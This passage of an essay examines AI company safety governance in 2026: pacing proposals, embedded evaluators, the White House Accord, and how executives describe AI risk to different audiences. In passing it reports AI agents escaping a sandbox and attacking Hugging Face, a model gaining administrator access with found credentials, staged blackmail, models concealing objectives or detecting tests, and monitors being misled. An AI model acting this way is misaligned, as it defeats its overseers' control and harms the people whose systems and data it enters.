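The same report describes an experiment on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Anthropic measured how much of the gap could be closed between the weak model's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. A team of Claude agents closed 97% of it in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did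 not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. The main objection to AI monitors is that they can have the same blind spots as the models they watch, or be misled by what those models write. One of Anthropic's monitors would have missed a break-in for that reason.

Since 2023, Elon Musk has proposed a different kind of safe model, one that seeks the truth above all. He argues that an AI that tries to understand the universe would keep people around because they are an interesting part of it. This assumes that an AI curious about people would also care for them, but a biologist fascinated by frogs may still dissect them. The proposal also doesn't say who decides what is true. In July 2025, users noticed that Musk's own model, Grok 4, sometimes looked up his posts before answering contentious questions. If Grok were the problem, xAI would be judging whether its own model was seeking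 the truth. Musk's later idea of letting competitors examine each new model would constrain him much better.

Mustafa Suleyman calls his alternative "humanist superintelligence". In a November 2025 essay, he wrote that Microsoft should build extremely capable systems for particular purposes, such as medical diagnosis, and keep them within limits and under human direction. He does not want to build a system with unlimited abilities and a high degree of autonomy. Unlike the other technical remedies, this one requires its sponsor to give something up. But an agent can still act beyond a narrow task, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did when their task was only to pass a test. Customers will probably keep asking for more autonomy, and Microsoft decides for itself where to set the limits.

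### Releases, frameworks and outside bodies

Sam Altman has long argued for gradual release, in which OpenAI puts out a series of models, each somewhat stronger than the last, so that people can find problems while the stakes are low. The approach assumes that failures will show up after release and start small. The Hugging Face attack was small enough to learn from, but it happened during a test and involved an unreleased OpenAI model. Gradual release also gives a company a reason to put a model out, which makes it poorly suited to restraining a company when its model is the problem.

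The leading companies also publish safety frameworks, which set out what safeguards a model needs as it becomes more dangerous. Critics object that a company can rewrite its framework when the rules become inconvenient. Anthropic partly answers this objection with *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), a public archive of goals that it has completed or "meaningfully modified". One goal, from February 2026, was to get better at finding ways around its own filters against chemical and biological weapons, and to match everyone in its bug bounty program by January 2027. The program pays outsiders for such discoveries. Anthropic declared the goal complete in October 2026. Most companies don't disclose this much, but Anthropic itself set the goal, ran the comparison and decided that it had passed.

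In June 2026, Amodei said that publishing such documents was no longer enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared frontier models to airliners and asked for an equivalent of the Federal Aviation Administration, the US agency that certifies aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a release.

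Anthropic published a proposal alongside the essay. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the proposal would cover developers who use more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train a model and who either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would have to publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days and hire at least one independent evaluator.

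In May 2023, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI proposed an international authority for superintelligence, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would inspect any project above a certain size, require audits and restrict what the developer could release. These rules would apply to OpenAI and its competitors alike. But governments have not created such an authority, and until they do, proposing one does not restrict a company.

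### Amodei's three steps

Pacing means limiting how fast AI capabilities rise. In September 2026, Amodei wrote that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outsiders would confirm that they had done so. In November he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

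His September plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order.

1. Every frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's. They check that the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress", with help from their governments.
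3. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, above all China's, that each side can verify.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, which doesn't slow development. Amodei considers that step the key to the others, because nobody can trust a rival's promise to slow down without being able to check it. The second step would slow development, but Anthropic did not promise to take it alone. The company had been working on a coordinated slowdown for months. In June, it promised to bring together governments, researchers and rivals to find out whether one could work, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

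### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Six days after the essay, Anthropic named Accenture, a large consulting company, as the first of the evaluators. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that embedded evaluators can observe models during training, follow the company's decisions about building and deploying them, and talk to its staff. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years.

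In October Anthropic gave six METR employees desks, equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and mentions early talks with Hugging Face. Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked, would help inspect Anthropic's agents if the talks succeed.

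METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes an earlier, less intrusive pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. An outsider with that access can test a model thoroughly, but an evaluator working inside the company can also ask an engineer why the team skipped a test.

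Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. It can require METR to remove non-public information, and did so heavily in November. The agreement allows METR to tell readers when information has been removed and whether its findings depend on it. This is a sensible compromise, because some of the details could help attackers or competitors. But the public still has to trust METR's judgment instead of Anthropic's, with little chance to check either.

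Evaluators also need to know what to do with the access they get. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports widespread questions about the state of the science and the independence of evaluators. Irene Solaiman, who runs policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

If Claude were the problem, the evaluators could find out and say so publicly. That could embarrass Anthropic into stopping, but the evaluators cannot force it to.

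### Five principles for a law

On 30 November Amodei published the outline of a law that would give outsiders that power. The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Parekh, who writes a newsletter on AI, describes both the proposal and Anthropic's own measures in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026).

| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic has done so far |
|---|---|---|
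| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a frontier model enters training or internal use, and disclosure of serious incidents | Publishes risk reports; has disclosed four break-ins |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or licensed outsiders, with power to block releases and internal training | Has had METR review several risk reports |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with access like an employee's | Has let in METR; is working with Accenture and SecureBio |
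| Speed limit on self-improvement | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model can help improve the next one | Has adopted a wait of 14 days |
| Pacing the frontier | No training or deployment above set levels of capability without matching gains in safety and security | Has put off the first stage of training its next model from November to January at the earliest; has paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve |

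The most important change since June is that Amodei's November proposal covers training and internal use as well as release. His earlier version let the government block a model's release, but it would not have stopped OpenAI from running the unreleased model that helped attack Hugging Face.

The speed limit is the newest idea, and Parekh thinks Amodei is the first head of a frontier company to propose one. It slows a company by less than the length of the wait, because researchers can carry on with their older models in the meantime. If the new model would make their work *s* times as fast as the old one does, the setback is:

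delay = length of the wait × (1 − 1 ÷ *s*)

If a new model doubles the speed of research, Anthropic's 14-day wait sets the company back 7 days, and a 90-day wait would set it back 45. If the model makes research ten times as fast, a 90-day wait would set the company back 81 days. The rule therefore delays research most when a new model brings the kind of sudden jump that Amodei fears. Anthropic's version lets its safety and security staff use the new model from the first day, which gives them a two-week head start.

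The rule's effect depends on what counts as "significantly more capable". Google released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks that autumn, and a company that improves its models in small steps might never trigger the rule. If the company itself decides when those steps add up to a significant increase, the rule will not constrain it when it matters most.

In June the AI researcher Jeremy Howard proposed a harsher test of sincerity (quoted in Willison, 2026). The laboratory with the best model should agree not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else should have access to it. Howard, who opposes slowing self-improvement, complained that Anthropic was doing the reverse. He was wrong to claim that the frontier would by definition stand still under his rule, because a rival could use the model to overtake its maker. But he was right that a leader who wants a slowdown can begin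 with his own laboratory. Anthropic's 14 days are a small step toward the first half of Howard's rule, but the company has also stopped releasing its newest models to others, which goes against the second half.

Anthropic has made some sacrifices. It had already moved dozens of technical staff from improving capabilities to alignment and security work, and it is now moving more than 100 others. Amodei points out that six weeks is a long time when the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors don't seem to have minded, since the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. Parekh reports that Amodei describes these measures as experiments and not as permanent commitments, so Anthropic could drop them as soon as a competitor pulled ahead.

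OpenAI has mostly slowed particular models, as when it delayed Astra and halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra. It has also published its standard for reporting misaligned behavior. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman promised to match Anthropic in giving outside evaluators employee-like access. Huo reports that OpenAI was expanding its work with outside evaluators by the end of September, but this work may not include that access. OpenAI has therefore held back a finished product, which is costly, while Anthropic has gone further in writing rules for itself before the next problem appears.

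### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Trump administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general. According to Basu, the one-page text calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", which include outside evaluators and independent oversight by each company's board.

The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called it "morally binding", but *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it creates no legally binding rules. The accord does refer vaguely to future "laws or regulations". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

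Eleven days before the signing, Anthropic wrote that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should be able to see or how they should report their findings. Without such standards, each signer can largely decide how much its own evaluators see.

None of the reported commitments limits how fast a company can develop AI. If an auditor found that a company had lost control of a model, the auditor would report this to the board, which could let the work continue. The accord still matters for companies such as Meta and Nvidia, because their leaders had argued that the market would keep AI safe and have now agreed to outside audits.

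### Can companies police themselves?

Dave Karpf, who has studied the manifestos of technology executives for years, believes Amodei is sincere but thinks he should not be in charge of the slowdown. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them whenever they get in its way.

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf replies that those supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose severe fines. Without that threat, he expects the relationship between evaluators and AI companies to be closer to the one between Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that was supposed to check its books.

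He also asks who will pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator who works in its offices and does similar work for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for a job there, and may not want to annoy a future employer. If Anthropic's backers pay evaluators as much as its staff earn, the evaluators depend on the company in another way. Karpf quotes the blogger SE Gyges, who says that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has.

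The arrangement with Accenture supports Karpf. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold its shares or depend on it financially. Yet Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic concedes the money should come from a shared fund or from governments, and says it is paying because neither source exists yet. That explanation is fair for a first year, but becomes less convincing if nobody sets up the fund.

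METR's conduct so far counts against Karpf's view. In November, while its staff depended on Anthropic for access, METR wrote that the company's July models had plausibly crossed its own early warning threshold. An evaluator worried about losing access might have left that out. But one critical report doesn't prove that METR will stay independent for years, particularly since Anthropic can end the arrangement after a more critical one.

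Karpf is only partly fair in describing Amodei as someone who trusts the industry to regulate itself. In June, Amodei had asked for mandatory tests and for the government to have the power to block models, and his November proposals go further. Karpf is more convincing in arguing that Amodei asks the government to require what Anthropic already does, which burdens Anthropic less than its rivals. That is true of the evaluators and the risk reports, but not of a 90-day wait or an outsider who can halt Anthropic's training.

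Karpf would rather start with regulators who can act without anyone's permission. He cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency. She argues that the FTC could already be much more aggressive in holding AI companies liable for harm. Liability would bind a company whose own model caused damage, but only after the damage was done.

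### Are the proposals too weak?

Olson wants Anthropic to halt its research on AI that builds its own successors, and thinks embedding auditors only postpones the problem. Researchers say they can do the research in a sealed-off sandbox, but OpenAI's agents got out of theirs.

She cites a precedent from 1974, when leading biologists agreed to a voluntary moratorium on some kinds of gene splicing because they feared the results. She also thinks Anthropic could afford to stop, because most businesses are still struggling to use the AI they already have and Anthropic could earn a great deal by helping them.

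Amodei thinks a halt would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first and would delay cures for diseases. He also argues for what he calls a race to the top, in which a careful company's success leads its rivals to be more careful too. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies soon take an interest in the practice. The argument depends on Anthropic staying near the front, which Amodei acknowledges also speeds up the whole field. That is a serious drawback, and he offers only his own judgment that Anthropic's record justifies it.

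The biologists' moratorium supports both sides. Scientists did stop their work, which shows that a field can pause. They also agreed within a year to resume most of it under safety rules, which looks rather like pacing. But they were a small group of academics without shareholders, and they worked out the precautions they needed in only a few months, whereas nobody yet knows what precautions would make self-improving AI safe.

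Since Olson wrote in September, Amodei has added the speed limit, which is aimed at the research that worries her most. A 14-day wait still looks very short compared with his forecast that a disaster could come within 6 to 12 months. The law he wants is much closer in scale to the danger he describes, and the gap between the wait and the law is the best evidence for her view. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* likewise argued that Anthropic was right to issue the warning in its June report but had understated how hard the technology would be to control. Other critics see much less reason to slow down. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not "really see the cause for concern", since AI that writes more code is helpful but doesn't show that a runaway process has begun.

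### China and competition law

A slowdown among democracies would give China time to catch up. Amodei accepts this and proposes combining the slowdown with tighter controls on exports of advanced chips. He estimates that the leading American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. A 90-day wait that delays a company by 45 days would use up a quarter of a six-month lead. The United States would still be ahead after one or two such delays. If the law imposed the same wait on every major new model, the lead would disappear unless the export controls widened it or China slowed down too.

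So the second step can't last very long without the third. The US and Chinese governments have made a little progress by agreeing to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. More than 1,300 employees of American frontier companies have also signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort on pacing automated AI development. Fist and Khan's *Should we pace AI self improvement* reports that the official accounts of OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. The signatories ask for work on the tools that pacing would need, which is a realistic place to begin because neither government could currently be sure that the other had kept its word.

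The legal objection is more immediate. US competition law restricts agreements between rivals to limit what they produce, and a pact to improve AI more slowly could look like one. Amodei acknowledged this in September and asked for a waiver. Four consumers have since sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies had already agreed to slow down. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordination would need a waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one.

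Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a "ruse" and suggest ways to organize safety talks until the US government takes the lead. Wariness of an exemption is reasonable, because companies that can legally discuss how fast to improve their products might also discuss prices. But they could do a lot without one, such as sharing safety tests and accident reports, as rivals in many industries do. An agreement on speed is much riskier, because it gives customers a worse product than competition would have. Constantin notes that in Europe the companies have nobody to ask for a waiver.

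A law would avoid most of this difficulty. If Congress required every frontier company to wait 90 days, companies would not need to reach an agreement with rivals, and none could drop the rule when it applied to its own model. Until such a law passes, the lawsuit gives executives a new reason to be careful about what they say publicly about slowing down.

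## How the message changes between interviews, hearings and investor documents

Company leaders already describe the same danger differently to podcast hosts, senators and shareholders, and a lawsuit gives them another reason to consider their audience. Comparing what one person said in several places within a few months helps show how much the audience matters, because his views and the technology had little time to change.

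### Altman's answers in early 2023

Altman spoke to many audiences in the first half of 2023. *Sam Altman, the man behind ChatGPT, is increasingly alarmed* (Shin, 2023) collects 15 of his remarks, most from those months. In a February blog post, where he could choose his own subject, Altman wrote that "a misaligned superintelligent AGI could cause grievous harm to the world". He added that an autocratic regime with a decisive lead in superintelligence could also cause such harm.

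On television he named dangers that viewers could easily picture. He told Fox News that he was scared of an AI that could design new pathogens or hack into computers, and he told ABC News about disinformation, cyberattacks and authoritarian governments.

A long podcast leaves time to discuss both near-term harms and human extinction. Altman told the host Lex Fridman that his current worries were "disinformation problems or economic shocks", which did not require superintelligence. When Fridman raised Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that AI will probably kill everyone, Altman accepted that there was some chance of it. He might not have mentioned that risk in a much shorter interview.

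In May, a senator asked Altman about his biggest nightmare, and Altman talked about jobs. Three weeks later, at an event held by the *Economic Times*, an Indian newspaper, he said he lost the most sleep over the thought that OpenAI might have "done something really bad" when it launched ChatGPT. He thought the system might have contained "something hard and complicated" that OpenAI had not understood.

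The two answers are hard to reconcile, since a nightmare and a cause of lost sleep are much the same thing. At the hearing, Altman was asking Congress for a licensing system for future models. If he had told the senators that he feared a product already on sale, they would probably have asked why OpenAI was still selling it. He may also have thought of different things on different days. Shin was looking for alarming remarks, so the collection is better evidence of the range of Altman's answers than of what he usually said.

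### Amodei's testimony in July 2023

Amodei testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee on 25 July 2023. In his written statement, he grouped the dangers of AI by when he expected them. The first group included bias, privacy and misinformation. The second, two to three years away, was misuse, above all the help AI might give someone making a biological weapon. He spent most of the statement on this second group. The third, long-term group included AI systems that act by themselves and become hard to control, and he acknowledged the concern that a powerful enough system could threaten humanity as a whole.

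He did not give the senators a probability of catastrophe in his written statement, but that October he told an interviewer he put it at 10 to 25%.

This is probably because the interviewer wanted to know what Amodei believed, while the senators wanted something to legislate about. Anthropic had spent months studying biological risks with specialists, so he could describe findings and propose tests, but he had mostly arguments about misaligned AI. His emphasis on misuse was therefore reasonable, but a senator who read only his statement would not have guessed that Amodei put the odds of disaster at one in ten or higher.

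### Customers, governments and investors in 2026

Amodei addressed several audiences in the ten weeks after he published his essay on pacing on 12 September 2026. On 15 September he repeated his call for a slowdown at Dreamforce, a conference full of business customers, according to a *Guardian* report quoted by Slashdot. He said that Anthropic had committed itself to outside evaluators and was "going to have a dialogue with the rest of the industry" about the other two steps of his plan. The word "dialogue" was mild compared with his recent warning that AI agents might seize the internet, but it was accurate because those steps had always depended on other companies and on governments.

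At the United Nations, Amodei and Altman both urged world leaders to work together on governing AI and warned that the technology could outpace humanity's ability to control it (Compton and Lachter, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs warn AI could threaten humanity without safeguards*, 23 September 2026). Loss of control was a natural subject there, since only governments can negotiate the international agreements that Amodei wants. Altman had been more ambivalent a month earlier on David Senra's podcast, where he had time to qualify his views and also worried about the liberty people might give up for safety.

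Amodei gave investors a more cheerful message in November. In the video for Anthropic's roadshow, the series of presentations a company gives to large investors before selling shares, he said that "if we do this right, we can create an age of miracles". The phrase "if we do this right" condenses a warning that took him nearly 4,000 words in September. He also said that Anthropic had to manage the technology's risks carefully while running a viable business, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026).

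Anthropic was also expected to tell investors that its potential market was worth more than $30 trillion. Karpf contrasted that figure with the September essay to argue that Amodei's concern "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". In May, SpaceX, which owns xAI, had put its potential market at $28.5 trillion, including $26.5 trillion from AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026).

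These figures are consistent with the warnings. A market of that size makes sense only if AI systems do a large share of the world's work, much of it with little supervision, and Amodei's fears depend on the same assumption. An investor who believes the $30 trillion figure therefore has less reason than most people to dismiss the danger.

### What Anthropic tells shareholders about the danger

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public has to file a prospectus, form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission. It lists "risk factors", the things that could hurt an investment. Lawyers help write this list partly to protect the company from lawsuits. Shareholders who lose money may sue if the company knew about a danger and left it out, while a warning about something that never happens does the company little harm. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*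 reports that Jay Ritter, an expert on share sales at the University of Florida, noted that long and sprawling lists are common.

Investor documents do not usually list extinction as a risk. In September 2026, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* included a mock disclosure, which warned that there was no guarantee the company's products would not "precipitate the collapse of civilization". According to the website The State of AI, Anthropic could either describe the danger as its own staff do, giving plaintiffs' lawyers, short sellers and hostile senators a document to quote, or play it down and have its own researchers contradict it in public. One of those researchers, Evan Hubinger, had just put the chance of human extinction from AI at more than 10%.

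Anthropic was mostly candid, but it worded its filing of 26 October carefully. The most quoted sentence begins "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers", and the concern is that "sufficiently advanced AI systems" could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without proper safeguards. Anthropic reports this concern without quite saying that it shares it, and the sentence is about advanced AI in general. ABC News wrote above its story, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), that Anthropic says "its products" could pose an existential risk, which goes further than the sentence in the filing.

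The sentence also mixes misuse with loss of control by mentioning systems that people misuse or weaponize alongside highly autonomous ones. Elsewhere, Anthropic separates the two and describes misaligned AI more precisely than most chief executives have. It warns that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention", and lists misalignment with human intentions, badly specified objectives and "self-preserving behaviors" as possible causes.

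Anthropic is most direct about loss of control when it describes its own use of Claude. It tells investors that its models write a growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including its safety research. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, the company warns that misaligned behavior in that work could introduce weaknesses into later models or lead to models "operating outside of our intended controls". When executives talk about self-improvement, they seldom mention the danger of flaws passing from one generation of models to the next.

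Anthropic also tells investors that its models are hard to check and have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. In a draft that Reuters reviewed in September, the company called the possibility that models notice they are being tested "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety" (The Straits Times, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, 2026).

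The filing also covers the four known break-ins. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) describes one in which a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed system settings and looked at someone's personal information. The filing is more open about the company's own models on this subject than Amodei was in his September essay, which gave Anthropic's incidents a single sentence.

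Some of the wording in the draft prospectus is softer. In 2025, Anthropic called its model's threats in a staged test blackmail, while the prospectus refers to behavior "resembling blackmail". The qualification may be fair, since the threatened engineer was fictional, but a lawyer is also more likely than a researcher to insist on it.

### Who gets hurt

Speeches about loss of control focus on harm to people, while a prospectus usually has to explain how the risk could affect the share price. Anthropic warns that its models might develop too quickly for adequate safety measures, which could lead to safety incidents, regulation or reputational harm and so "adversely affect our business". It adds that an accident with another company's AI could also hurt Anthropic, through public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses" (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include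 possible harms from runaway AI*).

Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* lists ways a safety failure can hurt shareholders, including legal liability, tighter regulation, security costs, slower deployment and lost trust among business customers. All of these apply only if the company still exists after the failure. Anthropic comes closer to describing the worst case when it discusses insurance. It warns that "no single insurer" might be able to cover the damage from a catastrophic AI incident, and potentially not even "the insurance industry in the aggregate".

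Chakravorti (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else, and that AI needs a second prospectus for the public. Chakravorti is right that the filing is meant to inform investors, though Anthropic does mention wider harms in it, such as weapons, surveillance states and the concentration of wealth and power. Anthropic also already publishes risk reports that serve part of the purpose of a second prospectus, but no regulator holds a company accountable for a risk report as securities law does for an S-1.

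The length of Anthropic's list of risk factors has attracted more attention than it deserves. The list fills 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 pages for SpaceX. Axios counted 69,800 words, more than four times as many as in Meta's filing. But a long list doesn't necessarily reflect concern about losing control of AI. Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, used 50,400 words, and many of Anthropic's pages cover ordinary business problems, such as the cost of computing, key staff and its dispute with the Pentagon.

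### What the other companies tell investors

OpenAI filed its prospectus confidentially in June 2026, so outsiders can't yet compare its risk factors with Altman's speeches. In an earlier financing round, OpenAI gave prospective investors a document with a long list of risks. The one that made news was its dependence on Microsoft for "a substantial portion of our financing and compute", according to Newsfilter. Journalists choose what to report from such a list, so it may also have included misaligned AI.

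Altman has publicly explained why OpenAI should not have public shareholders yet. In 2023 he told an audience in Abu Dhabi that once OpenAI developed superintelligence, it would probably make "decisions that public market investors would view very strangely". By late 2025 he considered going public the most likely path because the company needed so much capital. In September 2026 he ruled out a listing that year. *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026* (Stan, 2026) reports that he gave safety and alignment work as the reason and called it an "ill-advised moment to go public". *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026) also quotes that phrase.

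The sharpest contrast is between SpaceX's prospectus and the testimony of its chief executive. In the same spring that Musk told a jury AI "could kill us all", SpaceX warned investors about "allegations that our AI products were used to create nonconsensual explicit images". It added that inquiries into Grok could bring lawsuits, liability and lost access to some markets, according to Satter, Wang and Dastin. SpaceX also said that Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes carried heightened risks. These passages describe risks to the company from people misusing the product or choosing a ruder version of it. SpaceX treats even the real harm to the people in the images as a legal problem. Musk's larger fear may appear elsewhere in the 38 pages, so the contrast may not hold for the whole filing.

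Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta already have to publish risk factors every year. But a search by Saeri and colleagues that covered annual reports found that only two of the 13 AI developers among the largest listed companies acknowledged misalignment. On that evidence, Anthropic's filing is an exception. Legal pressure to list every risk does not by itself lead companies to warn about misaligned AI, so Anthropic's convictions, or its reputation for having them, must explain part of the difference.

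| Setting | Example | Is misaligned or uncontrolled AI mentioned? | Who suffers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blog post | Altman, February 2023 | Yes, as a "misaligned superintelligent AGI" | The world |
| Television | Altman, early 2023 | Not clearly; he mentions pathogens, hacking and disinformation | The public |
| Senate, in writing | Amodei, July 2023 | Yes, as a long-term danger | Humanity |
| United Nations | Altman and Amodei, September 2026 | Yes, technology that outpaces human control | Humanity |
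| Roadshow video | Amodei, November 2026 | Only as risks that Anthropic must manage | He doesn't say |
| Prospectus | Anthropic, October 2026 | Yes, including Anthropic's own models | People, and through them the business |
| Prospectus | SpaceX, May 2026 | Not in the reported passages, which concern Grok's images | Mainly the company |
| Investor document | OpenAI, early 2026 | Not in the reported passage, which concerns Microsoft | The company |

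### Do the differences amount to inconsistency?

A leader who believes in both risks can consistently warn senators about bioweapons and a podcast host about extinction. He is inconsistent if his statements can't all be true, or if he gives one audience a false impression that he knows another of his statements would correct.

Amodei's "age of miracles" easily meets that standard, because he has written at length about both the benefits and the dangers, and the prospectus described the dangers to investors in great detail. His 2023 testimony meets it less clearly, because he mentioned the long-term danger but didn't tell the senators how likely he thought a catastrophe was.

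His call for pacing is harder to reconcile with what Anthropic told investors. In the draft prospectus, Anthropic said that new models drive its revenue and that it has to release them in a "continuous and overlapping cadence" to stay competitive. It called its safety work "resource-intensive", with unclear returns, and did not disclose how much it spent on it. Anthropic had said separately that safety took about 6% of its AI research computing in a sample week in July. It released a new version of its Opus model ten days after Amodei's essay appeared.

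None of this strictly contradicts the essay, since Amodei had not asked for a halt and had made limits on speed depend on other companies. But someone who read only the essay would expect Anthropic to slow down, while the prospectus alone would lead a reader to expect it to keep releasing models as fast as before. On 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic described how it had put off its next large training run and paused general release of new frontier models.

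The essay turned out to be the better guide to what Anthropic would do, at least for a few weeks. Investors who bought shares on the first day might reasonably have wanted to know how likely such a pause was. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its IPO, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*.

Karpf's broader charge is that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". Altman's decision shows that a delay was possible. Anthropic answers that the share sale itself helps reduce the risks, because it pays for a careful company to stay at the frontier. The weakness in that answer, as Mills points out, is that shareholders will press Anthropic to build better models than its rivals and may resent safety measures that get in the way. Amodei's actions are consistent with his stated beliefs if he is right that a careful company improves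 the whole industry, but they look much worse if he is wrong.

Altman's most serious omission was in his answer to the senator who asked about his biggest nightmare, where he left out a danger he had described in writing three months earlier. A company that omitted a known danger from a filing could be sued, but a witness who truthfully names a smaller worry runs little legal risk, even under oath, because it is very hard to prove what someone fears most.

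On an earnings call, analysts can ask follow-up questions, as a podcast host can, and securities law covers the answers. Amodei now runs a listed company, so an analyst may soon ask him whether Anthropic would hold back a profitable model that its evaluators did not trust. If he gave shareholders a softer answer than he gave in September, someone would probably notice.
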